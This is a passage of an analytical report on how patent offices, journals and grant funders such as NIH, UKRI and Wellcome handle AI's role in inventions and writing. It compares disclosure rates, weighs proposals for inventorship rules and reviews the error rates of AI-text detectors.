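Suppose Insilico sues a company for copying rentosertib, and the defendant argues that the named inventors did not invent it. The court would consider each claim separately. A claim to one molecule requires that someone had that structure in mind, and a claim to a family of compounds requires that they had an idea of the family.

The court would then look for evidence of when a person could first describe the invention precisely. Draft documents can settle this. In the AZT case, the company's scientists had written their idea into a draft patent application before the government results arrived, so they could show that the idea was theirs.

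Memories are less reliable, especially when a valuable patent depends on them. Someone who claims to be an inventor cannot prove it by their own testimony alone. They need corroboration, such as a notebook page that a colleague signed and dated at the time, or a co-worker who remembers hearing the idea. Bio.News' *Who invented what?*, a report on a panel, lists corroboration as one of three elements of joint inventorship, with conception and collaboration. In *Vanderbilt University v. ICOS*, university scientists claimed a share in the drug tadalafil and lost because they could not show that its inventors had relied on their work.

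A signed notebook page is weaker evidence of inventorship when the chemist may have copied the structure from a screen. The witness can confirm that the chemist drew the molecule on a certain day but may not know where it came from. The software's files would be better evidence, since they might contain the same structure from a week earlier. In a lawsuit, the defendant can demand those files and question the scientists under oath, which a journal editor cannot do. However, the patent holder may have deleted the files or never kept them.

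Drug Discovery News' *Data sharing and IP in AI drug discovery* describes companies that already document who made each decision and why, so that they can defend their inventors later. Wang describes such a process at Insilico. These records help honest companies, but the companies write them with a future lawsuit in mind.

A patent owner accused of passing off an AI's invention as human work is better protected than a student accused by an AI detector, because a granted patent is presumed valid and the challenger must prove otherwise by clear and convincing evidence. Firms whose marketing exaggerates their AI are the most likely to be falsely accused. Rai expects any savvy defendant to use a patent owner's promotional claims against it, so a company that oversold its software could have to defend its patents on molecules that its chemists designed.

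Hiding AI use is therefore easy when a company files for a patent, but it may cause serious problems later. To keep it hidden in a lawsuit, the company's scientists would have to give consistent false testimony, and files, publications and former employees would have to support it. But most patents never reach a court, and for those the inventors' declaration is the only check. Drugs are an exception because successful ones are valuable enough for competitors to copy and for patent owners to sue over.

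### Three ways out

Rai proposes rewarding applicants who disclose how they used AI and what people contributed. If the human involvement was sufficient, the examiner would put a statement of proper inventorship on the record, which courts could treat as a safe harbour against later challenges to inventorship. The description could be short, and Rai considers Insilico's two-page summary detailed enough. People who built and tested a specialised AI system or refined its results could count as inventors, but someone who typed a generic query could not.

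Rai also wants a stricter requirement that inventions be scientifically credible. Applicants could meet it partly by showing that they had used AI well, so describing the AI would help them win the patent. This is the only one of the three proposals that gives companies a reason to tell the office the truth. But examiners have little time, and they would be judging the applicant's own account. A company that exaggerated its scientists' part could gain protection from the lawsuit most likely to expose it, so the safe harbour would have to lapse if the account proved false. The office also cannot bind the courts, so judges or Congress would have to adopt the change.

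Goldstein and Holman propose that Congress replace "individual" with "inventive entity" in the definition of an inventor, abolish the oath and let an invention's owner apply without naming an inventor. Nobody would then need to lie about an AI's contribution, and no patent would fail because of one. A simpler fix would keep named inventors but stop courts from invalidating AI-conceived claims over inventorship. They reject it because it would tempt people who don't really qualify as inventors to overstate their part.

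Goldstein and Holman's plan removes the incentive to misreport by giving up the information. It would also make ownership less clear, since US patent rights start with the inventors and pass from them to employers. Without inventors, the company that ran the AI and the company that built it might both claim the molecule, and only their contract could settle who owns it. Goldstein and Holman see nothing in the Constitution that forbids their plan, but Rai doubts that the Constitution's word "inventor" covers non-humans.

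Shchetynin and colleagues propose that companies, universities and others create inventions with graded amounts of human and AI work, file for patents in several countries with an honest account of who or what did the work, and appeal every refusal. Judges would then have to rule on cases in which the human and AI contributions were known, and their rulings would show how much human contribution is enough.

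In an August 2024 pilot survey, 23 patent specialists and AI experts judged six hypothetical cases. In one, a person asked ChatGPT for a compact folding bicycle with a single general request. Only 17% of respondents agreed that this person qualified as the inventor, and 69% disagreed. When the person then requested specific changes, 30% agreed and 35% disagreed. In another case, a researcher chose the parameters for an AI simulation that improved an existing air purifier, and 65% agreed that the researcher qualified. The sample is tiny and the answers are opinions, not rulings, but they suggest that even specialists are split on the middle cases.

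The experiment also assumes that human contribution falls on a single scale with a threshold, although framing a problem and testing an answer are different kinds of contribution. And it works only if patent offices object to the named inventor. The European office doesn't examine whether the named inventor is the right one, and a US examiner who follows the 2025 guidance may accept the human name and grant the patent, leaving no refusal to appeal.

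## Journals: the AI-use statement

Most leading journals ask authors to state which AI tool they used and for what, usually in a sentence or two in the paper itself. Patent offices avoid asking this. A false statement to a journal carries less risk than a false inventor's declaration, because a competitor is unlikely to take the author to court years later and demand the chat logs.

### What a journal asks for

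He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, used language models to help sort the author instructions of 5,114 highly ranked journals. In January 2025, 3,556 of the journals allowed AI but required authors to disclose it, 1,529 had no policy that He and Bu could find, and 27, including the *Annals of Mathematics*, refused AI-generated papers. The remaining two allowed AI and did not require disclosure. One of these, the *Journal of Educational Evaluation for Health Professions*, explained that its editors could not screen for AI use consistently. By October, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure.

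A typical mandate is a short paragraph. The *Journal of World Prehistory* tells authors who used AI for writing, images or data to name the tool in the methods section and explain how they used it. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, offers a model sentence that begins "ChatGPT was utilized to generate sections of this Work", and advises authors to disclose if they are unsure. The editors interviewed for *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure*, who run journals on educating health professionals, mostly wanted authors to name the tool, say what they used it for and accept responsibility for the result.

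Authors often don't know where to put the AI-use statement. *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use* covers 29 orthopaedic and general medical journals with AI policies, 28 of which required disclosure. Eleven asked for it in the methods section and four in a separate section. Others asked for it in the cover letter or in several places, or didn't specify a place. One of the health-education editors had not yet seen a statement in the methods section, where their journal suggested putting it.

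It is harder to say which uses authors must disclose. Mohapatra and Pruthi checked 65 leading computer science conferences and found AI disclosure policies at 35, most of them borrowed from one of four professional societies. Two of the societies say only that authors should disclose any use, and none of the four specifies what details to give. "Any use" could include the voice-recognition software that a reader commenting on Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) had used for years because of a disability. The reader resented the idea of having it put in the same category as ChatGPT. Avi Staiman, who runs a company that edits and translates researchers' papers, asks on the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen whether authors must now declare a literature search on Google Scholar Labs when nobody declares one on ordinary Google Scholar. Other publishers treat routine copyediting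 separately, as *Disclosure is not documentation* notes, so authors have to decide where copyediting ends.

### Seventy-six statements in 75,000 papers

He and Bu then tried to measure whether the policies had any effect, using 5.2 million papers published in these journals between January 2021 and June 2025. They did not try to judge individual papers. Language models favour certain adjectives, so He and Bu treated the adjectives in a large group of abstracts as a mixture of two vocabularies, one human and one machine, and looked for the mixture that fitted best:

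observed frequencies ≈ (1 − α) × human frequencies + α × AI frequencies

Suppose human authors use "intricate" once per 10,000 words and language models use it 11 times. If a month's abstracts contain it three times per 10,000 words, the estimate of α from that word alone is 0.2. The real calculation combines all the adjectives.

The estimated AI share rose steeply from 2023, at about the same rate in journals with and without a policy. This is limited evidence against the policies. He and Bu knew which journals had a policy in January 2025 but not when each had adopted it, so many papers in the "with policy" group may have appeared before the policy did. Nearly all of the journals that require disclosure also allow AI for writing and editing. There is no reason to expect such a rule to reduce AI use, and its success depends on whether authors disclose.

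He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76, or about 0.1%, that disclosed AI help with the writing. The disclosure rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in the first three months of 2025, when they estimated that the rate of AI use was about 40 times as high.

The true rate was probably low, but 0.1% understates it. More than half of the 75,172 papers came out in 2023, when many authors had submitted before their journal had a rule. The 0.43% is based on at most twenty papers. He and Bu also left out statements about other uses of AI, such as coding and data analysis. Other counts are higher. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* found statements in 51 of 2,046 empirical articles (2.5%).

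In a letter to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which published the study in 2026, Wang objected to the missing policy dates and the publication lag, and pointed out that some authors disclose AI use in a cover letter or submission form that readers never see. In *Reply to Wang*, He and Bu (2026) answer that they never claimed to measure the causal effect of each policy, and that disclosures hidden from readers "do not provide public transparency". That is a fair answer about readers, but it leaves open whether authors are more candid with editors, which only the journals' own records can show.

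### What authors tell the editors

Two medical publishers have measured how often authors disclose AI use. BMJ Group made disclosure compulsory at submission in April 2024. *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, 2026) examined 25,114 manuscripts sent to 49 of the group's journals and found that 5.7% disclosed AI use. The team's conference abstract, *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, reported that 87% of those 1,431 manuscripts disclosed using AI to improve the writing, 3% to collect or analyse data and 1% to write code. A journal's impact factor, acceptance rate and type of peer review made no difference to how often its authors disclosed.

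The *Journal of the American Medical Association* and the other JAMA Network journals require authors to state whether they used AI to create or edit the manuscript. In *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues counted 82,829 manuscripts submitted to 13 of these journals between September 2023 and May 2025. Authors declared AI use in only 2.7% of them, though the rate rose from 1.6% to 4.2% over the period. Half of the declared uses were for language and editing, and about 12% were for data analysis and statistics.

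Surveys suggest that far more researchers use AI than disclose it. AlFayyad and colleagues cite estimates from 28% to 76%, but a researcher who has used a chatbot may not have used one on a particular manuscript. Evanko and Di Natale offer a better comparison in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*. They ran a detector over submissions to ten journals of the American Association for Cancer Research. It flagged 23% of the abstracts submitted in 2024 and 10% of the methods sections, compared with 0.2% of abstracts from before ChatGPT. If BMJ authors used AI as often as these cancer researchers did, only about one user in four disclosed it.

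That figure is rough because the two groups of authors differ and the detector could not tell generated text from translated or edited text. The true figure may be worse for the authors, because the detector would find nothing to flag in an abstract if the author used AI only to analyse data.

### Where many authors disclose

Disclosure rates are quite different in some fields. Mohapatra and Pruthi found AI statements in 64% of submissions to ICLR 2026 (12,577 of 19,525) and in 40% of the 3,216 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing. Fourie's *AI and the research assistant* (2026) covers 24 series of economics working papers, including those of the National Bureau of Economic Research and several central banks. Researchers circulate these papers before journal publication. Of those issued between July and October 2026, 21% disclosed AI use.

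| Setting | Period | How authors disclose | Share disclosing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked journals, published papers | 2023 to early 2025 | In the text, under varying rules | 0.1% (writing help only) | He and Bu |
| 13 JAMA Network journals, submissions | Sept 2023 to May 2025 | Compulsory question | 2.7% | Perlis and colleagues |
| 49 BMJ Group journals, submissions | Apr to Nov 2024 | Compulsory at submission | 5.7% | AlFayyad and colleagues |
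| EMNLP, accepted papers | 2025 | Checklist or main text | 40% | Mohapatra and Pruthi |
| ICLR, submissions | For the 2026 conference | Separate section, encouraged | 64% | Mohapatra and Pruthi |
| Economics working papers | July to Oct 2026 | Mostly voluntary | 21% | Fourie |

Whether the question is compulsory can't explain the differences in disclosure rates. The two medical publishers require an answer and get few disclosures, while ICLR only encouraged authors to add a section and got many. Timing explains some of this. In the second half of 2024, when BMJ Group collected most of the data behind its 5.7% figure, 3% of economics papers disclosed AI use. The economics rate reached 6% in early 2025, 11% in early 2026 and 21% that autumn. The medical figures are old, so today's would probably be higher.

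Disclosure also depends on the field. Computer scientists build these tools, and earlier surveys found them more open than other researchers to using AI and to disclosing it. Once most papers at a conference carry a statement, having one no longer makes a paper stand out, so authors have less to lose by disclosing. At medical journals, about one in twenty authors ticks "yes", so a disclosure there still stands out.

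Authors in these settings also disclose different uses of AI. At ICLR, 96.5% of the statements mentioned editing the paper and 16% mentioned code. Only 2% mentioned generating synthetic data, which readers would probably care about more. Nearly half listed tasks that AI had not done. Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same three-paragraph statement, word for word, in 95 submissions with no authors in common. In it, the authors say they used AI only to polish the language, developed all the ideas themselves, and take full responsibility. Pangram flagged this statement as AI-written.

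Some of those 95 teams may well have used AI only for polishing, but readers can't tell that from a copied paragraph, because an author who wanted to understate a larger use could copy the same one. ICLR's 64% shows that most authors are willing to admit to the most acceptable use of AI, but it is weak evidence of how many would admit to taking an idea from it.

About four in five of the economists' statements that Fourie could classify reported using AI for coding, data work, literature search, analysis or mathematical derivation, and most of the rest concerned writing alone. Counting only the statements about writing alone would cut the economists' rate for early 2025 from 6% to about 1%, narrowing the gap between Fourie's figures and He and Bu's.

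Fourie has some evidence that these statements are informative. Comparing papers by the same economist, he finds that those disclosing AI use credit 0.55 more research assistants on average and run about five pages longer, mostly in the appendices. He suggests that AI makes coding and data work easier, so researchers take on wider studies that need more help. The extra assistants appear only in papers where AI did research work, not in those disclosing only writing help. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that careful authors list all the help they had, from both people and software. Most of the evidence comes from a few of the 24 series, so the difference could still reflect the habits of particular institutions.

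He also ran a detector over the introductions and main text. Of 13,225 papers issued since 2023, it flagged 1,103 as resembling AI prose, and 891 disclosed AI use. Only about one in seven of the disclosing papers was flagged, and about one in eight of the flagged papers disclosed AI use. A journal that used a detector to check its AI statements would therefore fail to confirm most of the true ones, because having a model clean a dataset doesn't change how the introduction reads. It would also find hundreds of flagged papers with no disclosure, some because AI use was concealed and some because the detector was wrong.

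### Disclosing as a team

A sole author who discloses AI use admits to using it personally, whereas a team's statement usually says "we" and does not reveal which member used AI. In Fourie's model, which builds on this difference, one member of a team of *n* authors has used AI, and the team decides whether to disclose it.

- *s* is the loss of reputation for an author whom readers know to have used AI.
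- *r* is the probability, in readers' minds, that a paper without a statement used AI.
- *b* is the personal cost to each author of staying silent, such as a bad conscience or the risk of annoying an editor.

If the team discloses, readers suspect each author equally and each loses s/n. If the team stays silent, each loses only rs/n but also bears the cost b. Disclosure is therefore better when

b > (s/n)(1 − r).

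The right-hand side is smaller for larger teams, so they should disclose more readily. r has to be consistent with how often teams disclose, because the more AI users disclose, the less likely it is that a paper without a disclosure used AI. Suppose half of all papers use AI, s is 1, and b is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A solo author who used AI then discloses 38% of the time, a pair 63% and a team of five 83%.

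Larger teams did not disclose AI use more often. Solo economists disclosed slightly more often than teams, and when Fourie compared papers by the same economist, the number of authors made no detectable difference. In the BMJ figures, each extra author lowered the odds of disclosure by about 1%.

Fourie also tested a simpler idea, that every author independently has the same chance of prompting a statement. Disclosure would then rise almost in proportion to the number of authors, but it rose far less. One possible reason is that coauthors can veto a statement, and a bigger team is more likely to include someone who objects. Another is that the author filling in the form may not know that a colleague ran the discussion section through a chatbot, since the average BMJ submission had almost nine authors. That author could answer "no" in good faith and still be wrong.

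### Is silence a lie?

He and Bu suggest that authors may not disclose AI use because the rules are unclear and editors and reviewers might think less of them, and they call this a "cautious approach". Alex Glynn, who works on research literacy at the University of Louisville, rejected the phrase in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*. "I would describe it as a lie," he told Bradford, comparing it with hiding a conflict of interest.

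Staiman says he has trained more than 30,000 researchers over three years, and that they often tell him they use AI far more than they like to admit. They don't report it mainly because they fear that a single hostile editor or reviewer can get a paper rejected. Others resent the paperwork, which can take hours if a journal wants full records of the chats, or don't realize that the AI in their word processor counts. Some know that nobody checks. One early-career researcher told him that he reports AI use only for tasks he could not have done himself.

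The fear has some basis, since the experiments on the disclosure penalty found that readers mark down work whose authors admit to AI help. Evanko and Di Natale report that cancer manuscripts with AI-generated text were much more likely to be rejected before peer review, regardless of where their authors worked. This may be because weak papers contain more AI-generated text, but authors who hear of the finding will still be reluctant to disclose AI use.

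Whether an author who doesn't disclose AI use is lying depends on what the journal asked. The JAMA Network asks about editing as well as writing, so an author who polished the text with ChatGPT and answers "no" has given a false answer, even if out of fear. If a journal's only rule is a paragraph on its website about "substantive" use, an author who had a chatbot fix some grammar and says nothing may have read the rule correctly. A compulsory question is therefore useful even if nobody is caught, because it replaces an ambiguous silence with a definite answer.

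Glynn's comparison with conflicts of interest works less well for enforcement. A drug company that pays a researcher has its own record of the payment, which an editor or journalist can sometimes find. AI use rarely leaves a record that an editor could obtain, and an author can hide it by ticking "no" or leaving out a sentence. Authors who worry about detection can pay for help, and Staiman's company is seeing a surge of requests to "de-AI" text written or translated with AI. He says many of these clients think of AI writing as a kind of plagiarism, so they try to make it undetectable when the journal would have accepted it with a one-line statement.

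Honest authors can lose by declaring AI use. Mohapatra and Pruthi point out that declaring an AI translation may reveal to reviewers that the author is not a native English speaker, and they suggest hiding such declarations until the review is over. But a declaration can also protect an author if a detector later flags the paper, because it shows that they had already reported using AI to polish the text. An author who had no AI use to report has no such defence, so a journal that used detectors to find undisclosed AI use would risk accusing them falsely. The researchers He and Bu warn against using their own method this way, because it estimates AI use across large groups of papers and cannot identify individual offenders.

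### Asking about fewer things

Glynn wants journals to remove ambiguity by ending exemptions such as the one for "light editing", so that everyone reports all AI use. That would be clear, but at ICLR, where the statements are mainly about editing, disclosure produced thousands of near-identical notes about grammar. A reader looking for the paper in which AI proposed the hypothesis would have to search through all of them.

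Others would ask for less. Resnik and Hosseini, whose 2026 proposal Mohapatra and Pruthi discuss, would require disclosure when AI directly affects the results or when authors use it to generate or analyse content, data or images. Mohapatra and Pruthi wanted to know what researchers themselves expect, so they asked 109 computer scientists to rate 21 tasks from 1 (no need to disclose) to 5 (always disclose). These are some of the averages:

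| Task | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | 4.02 |
| Proposing new hypotheses | 3.54 |
| Translating the paper | 3.31 |
| Cleaning and reformatting data | 3.24 |
| Creating or editing figures | 3.00 |
| Writing or editing code | 2.96 |
| Finding relevant literature | 2.46 |

Editing for readability also scored below 2.5, so the tasks that authors disclose most are among those readers least need to know about. Mohapatra and Pruthi propose mandatory disclosure for tasks that score 3.5 or more, recommended disclosure from 2.5 to 3.5, and optional disclosure below that. Only three tasks score 3.5 or more: generating synthetic data, proposing hypotheses, and developing theories or conceptual frameworks.

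This would spare most authors from declaring their grammar checks, and it would remove a common reason for silence, since nobody needs to hide a use the journal doesn't ask about. The boundaries between tiers are less convincing. Disclosure is mandatory for proposing a hypothesis, rated 3.54, while identifying a gap in existing research is a tier lower, although one often leads to the other. Code is in the middle tier, yet an error in analysis code can change a paper's findings, and Resnik and Hosseini's rule would cover code that affects the results. The ratings come from volunteers in one field who disagreed widely, so another group might draw the lines elsewhere.

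A list of tasks doesn't account for how closely the author supervised the AI. The same respondents rated disclosure about half a point more necessary when the AI did most of a task with little checking, and almost half a point less necessary when the author led the work and checked it closely. A journal could also ask about supervision, but authors would be judging their own diligence.

Asking only about tasks that affect the findings also leaves journals with answers that are harder to check than a claim about polished prose. Mohapatra and Pruthi's suggested template partly makes up for this by asking authors to state, for each mandatory task, whether AI did it, did not do it, or the task doesn't apply. An author who took the hypothesis from a chatbot could not hide this by mentioning only language editing. They would have to write that AI had not proposed the hypothesis, which a coauthor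 with a saved transcript could prove false.

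## Grants: detection software at the US National Institutes of Health

NIH, the main public funder of American medical research, uses software to look for AI-generated text in grant applications. NIH (2025) set out the rules in notice NOT-OD-25-132, which applies to applications due from 25 September 2025.

Under the notice, NIH will not consider applications that AI "substantially developed", in whole or in part. If NIH detects AI use after awarding a grant, it may refer the case to the Office of Research Integrity, which deals with misconduct in federally funded health research. It may also refuse to pay costs, suspend or end the grant, and withhold future grants. The notice also limits each principal investigator (the researcher who leads a project) to six applications a year.

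The notice doesn't define "substantially developed", name the software, give the score that triggers action, or explain how an applicant can contest a flag. At least one university, the University of California, San Francisco, has added its own requirement. Its principal investigators must certify that an application is "my own original ideas and is not substantially developed by AI", according to UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*.

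The NIH rule is meant to protect original ideas, but detection software analyzes wording, so an applicant who took the idea from a chatbot and wrote every sentence themselves will probably pass.

### Enforcement so far

In May 2026, NIH (2026) and the Office of Research Integrity issued a joint reminder about AI. They wrote that they had "occasionally observed challenges" with the tools, but gave no figures for rejected applications or referred grants. These figures do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell how often the software has flagged anyone or how often it was right.

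Research misconduct generally means fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. An accurate application that a chatbot wrote without copying anyone doesn't clearly fit any of the three. The examples in the reminder mostly involve another fault as well, such as invented data, copied text or references to papers that don't exist. Anyone can check whether a cited paper exists, so finding fake references doesn't require a detector.

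The reminder also advises researchers to describe clearly how they used AI to prepare an application. NIH does not promise to ignore these disclosures, so an applicant who admits heavy use gives the agency better evidence than its detection software could.

### From a text to a flag

Detectors mostly work in one of two ways. The older way is to measure how predictable a text is. The detector passes the text to a language model, which gives each word a probability based on the words before it. Language models tend to choose likely words, so a very predictable text looks machine-made. The usual measure is perplexity:

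perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of words and pᵢ is the probability of the i-th word. Four words with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 have a perplexity of about 2.8. If the last word is more surprising, with a probability of 0.001, perplexity rises to about 11.

The other way is to train a classifier on many examples of human and AI writing. Emi and Spero (2024), from the company that makes the detector Pangram, describe a method for reducing false positives. They find human texts that the classifier wrongly labels as AI, have a language model write a close counterpart to each one, and train the classifier on both. Because the two texts have the same subject, the classifier has to learn differences in the writing.

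The conference NeurIPS explained how Pangram turned these probabilities into a score for papers submitted to its 2026 position paper track. The software splits a paper into windows of text, estimates the probability that each window contains AI writing, and flags the windows above 0.75. The paper's score is the percentage of windows flagged. A paper that scores 100% can still include sentences written by a human, because a flagged window can contain them. Of the 969 submissions, 273 scored 100%.

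The institution must then choose the score at which it acts. A higher threshold produces fewer false accusations but misses more AI text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, recommend starting from the error an institution is least willing to make. It might accept no more than 5 false flags per 1,000 human texts, then choose the detector and threshold that miss the least AI text within that limit. NIH could publish a limit like this without helping anyone evade its software.

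### Error rates in independent tests

Jabarian and Imas collected about 2,000 human passages, including news articles, novels and résumés, and had four language models write counterparts. They then ran three commercial detectors and one open-source detector on both sets, according to their business school, Chicago Booth. Pangram made almost no errors on medium and long passages. GPTZero and OriginalityAI wrongly flagged at most 1% of the longer human texts but struggled with very short ones, The Decoder reports. The open-source tool did far worse, with false positive rates of up to 78%, according to a summary by BFI (2025), a University of Chicago economics institute. Jabarian and Imas found that only Pangram could meet a 0.5% limit on false positives without losing accuracy.

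The research organisation Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of the same three commercial detectors. The human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words, published before 2022 by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Three recent models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote the AI passages, either from a short prompt or by imitating an author from five samples of their writing.

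| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text wrongly flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| AI text from a short prompt, missed | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| AI text imitating an author, missed | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| The same, scientific writing only | 25% | 24% | 29% |

*Synthetic Sources?*, another 2026 test, also found no false positives for Pangram or GPTZero in 200 human texts. Even so, zero errors in 495 passages is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, which would mean hundreds of false flags a year at an agency the size of NIH. Pangram's own audits put its false positive rate at about 1 in 10,000, according to *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?* (2026), Jessica's post on a statistics blog.

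None of these tests used grant applications. The closest material was the scientific writing in Epoch AI's test, where the detectors missed about a quarter of the imitations. An applicant who has written grants before already has samples for a model to imitate, so this kind of concealment would take very little effort.

### Edited text

Detectors do much worse on text that mixes human and machine work. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) cites a benchmark of two open-source detectors, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, set to flag 1% of human text. They caught 91–94% of the text that a model generated directly but only 15–31% of human text that a model had rewritten. Missing some of the rewritten text may be acceptable to NIH, which lets applicants polish their text with AI. But a funder that permits polishing and prohibits using AI to develop applications needs a tool that can tell the two apart,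 and *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) argues that a similar rule for peer reviewers cannot be enforced yet.

Commercial rewriting tools alter AI text to get it past detectors. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), one such tool lowered Pangram's average score on recent short texts to 0.03–0.04. Agreement between Pangram and GPTZero fell from moderate to weak after the rewriting, so a second detector would be little help in confirming the first.

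Two good detectors can disagree even on ordinary text. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 newspaper articles that Pangram had labelled as AI. GPTZero labelled 108 of them human, so at least one detector was wrong about each of those 108 articles.

### Writers whose first language is not English

In a well-known failure in 2023, seven detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, but correctly classified almost all essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) attributes this to perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, because people with a smaller English vocabulary choose more predictable words. When the researchers had ChatGPT improve the vocabulary of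 the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged far fewer of them, even though the essays now included AI edits.

Detectors have improved since then, but unevenly. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) studied 135,389 manuscripts by non-native writers and professionally edited versions of them. Across 13 detectors, the false positive rate on human text ranged from 0% to 100%. The same corrections raised the AI score in some detectors and lowered it in others, so a researcher who pays for editing cannot know how it will affect the result.

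*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes that the company Turnitin found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words. Grant applications are much longer, which should help. The same paper reports anecdotal evidence that people and software both mistake autistic writing for AI. It also points out that a detector can't provide evidence for its verdict. A flagged applicant has only a score to dispute, whereas plagiarism software shows the copied passage next to its source.

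### An example with 50,000 applications

Suppose a funder receives 50,000 applications and AI wrote 20% of them. Its detector catches 90% of the AI-written applications and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If light editing hides most AI text, the catch rate might fall to 30%, which is roughly the best result for rewritten text in the benchmark above.

| | Detector catches 90% | Detector catches 30% |
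|---|---|---|
| AI-written applications flagged | 9,000 | 3,000 |
| AI-written applications missed | 1,000 | 7,000 |
| Honest applications flagged | 400 | 400 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 4% | 12% |

Editing AI-generated text helps applicants who conceal AI use avoid detection, so the 3,000 caught are mostly people who made no effort to hide it. Editing does not help the 400 honest applicants, because they had no AI text to edit.

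With a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, the funder would wrongly flag only 4 applicants, and its main problem would be the 7,000 it missed. At Originality.ai's 4% rate, it would wrongly flag 1,600, and about a third of all flags would be wrong at the lower catch rate. NIH has not said which detector it uses, so applicants can't tell which case applies to them.

The error rate for some groups can also be much higher than the average. Suppose a quarter of the 40,000 honest applicants write English as a second language, and the detector flags 3% of them but only a third of 1% of the rest. The overall rate is still 1%, but 300 of the 400 false accusations fall on the 10,000 non-native writers.

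### How much AI is in real proposals

Unsuccessful proposals are normally confidential, so most studies cover only funded ones. For *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) obtained every proposal that two large American universities sent to NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF) with requested start dates from 2021 to 2025, about 4,100 for NIH and 1,600 for NSF. They estimated AI use in the abstracts from word frequencies, much as He and Bu did for journals, and found that it rose steeply from 2023. Most abstracts fell into one of two groups, with either almost no sentences or about 10–15% appearing to be AI-modified.

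The researchers then compared proposals by the same investigator. At NIH, the chance of funding was about 4 percentage points higher for a proposal with high AI use than for one with low AI use. There was no such difference at NSF. At both agencies, proposals with more AI use were also closer in content to projects the agency had recently funded. Style didn't seem to explain this, because the measured distinctiveness of abstracts from 2021 barely changed when a model rewrote them.

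This is a correlation, and Qian and colleagues suggest that investigators may instead use AI more for safe projects that were already likely to win funding. The data cover only abstracts from two universities. If AI does help, applicants at the agency with the strictest rule have the most to gain from secretly breaking it.

Naser (2026), in *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, counted words and phrases that language models overuse in 221,425 funded abstracts. After ChatGPT's release they became 27% more frequent at NIH, 52% at NSF and 54% at UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the body that oversees Britain's public research councils. By 2026 the rate was falling at NSF and UKRI but still rising at NIH. This difference is weak evidence against NIH's rule, because newer models may use fewer of these words and many grants awarded in 2026 were applied for before the rule.

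Naser also estimated a lower bound of between 1.4% and 3.7% for the share of funded NIH abstracts written with substantial AI help. The true share is probably higher, but if AI wrote only 3% of the 50,000 applications in the example above, a detector with a 30% catch rate and a 1% false positive rate would correctly flag 450 applications and wrongly flag 485.

### Asking applicants in the UK

UKRI relies on disclosure. In *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment*, it expects applicants to be open about substantive uses of AI, such as developing hypotheses, analysing data or writing code. They need not mention using AI to translate text, improve their English or cut the word count. They may not have AI generate a whole application, or a section of one, without human involvement. UKRI promises that disclosures will not affect the assessment, and it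 forbids assessors from speculating about whether an applicant used AI.

In Wu, Zhang and Mehra's model of online platforms, this promise sets f, the share of value left after disclosure, to 1. Applicants who disclose then lose nothing, so concealing AI use can't leave them better off, however weak the detection is. But this holds only if they believe the promise. Those who fear that a panel will quietly mark them down still have a reason to say nothing, and UKRI has no routine check that would expose them.

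The medical charity Wellcome goes a little further than UKRI. Its *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in our grant application process* requires applicants to declare substantive use, and Wellcome collects the answers only to monitor how people use AI. Both funders investigate alleged misuse, and UKRI can indefinitely bar an offender from applying. Because no software routinely flags applicants, honest applicants with an unusual writing style are much less likely to be accused. But the funders learn only what applicants choose to tell them.

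### Counting applications instead

NIH adopted its limit of six applications because some investigators had submitted more than 40 in a single round with the help of AI. NIH can enforce the limit without knowing whether AI wrote an application, because it only has to count the applications that carry an investigator's name. Rewriting the text to hide AI use therefore doesn't get around the limit. An investigator who wants to submit a seventh application needs a colleague to lead it, which uses up one of the colleague's six.

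A cap avoids false accusations, but it also restricts people who never used AI. NIH expected the cap to affect few applicants, since only 1.3% had submitted more than six applications in 2024. University of Maryland, Baltimore's *NOT-OD-25-132* (2025) explains the counting rules to its staff. Resubmissions count, so an investigator who submits three ideas and revises each one after a rejection has used the whole allowance. A project with two joint leaders counts as one application for each. Co-investigators are exempt, as are training and conference grants. The rule therefore most restricts people who lead several collaborations or whose projects need a second attempt, and it doesn't affect a researcher who uses a chatbot to write one application a year.

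The cap on applications per investigator has not reduced the total number submitted. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports a record 33,640 applications for the round that ended in May 2026 and more than 35,000 for January 2027, with some still to come. In most meetings, reviewers will discuss only 30–35% of applications, down from about half. If a typical investigator submits two applications a year, they can use AI to help triple that and stay within the cap.

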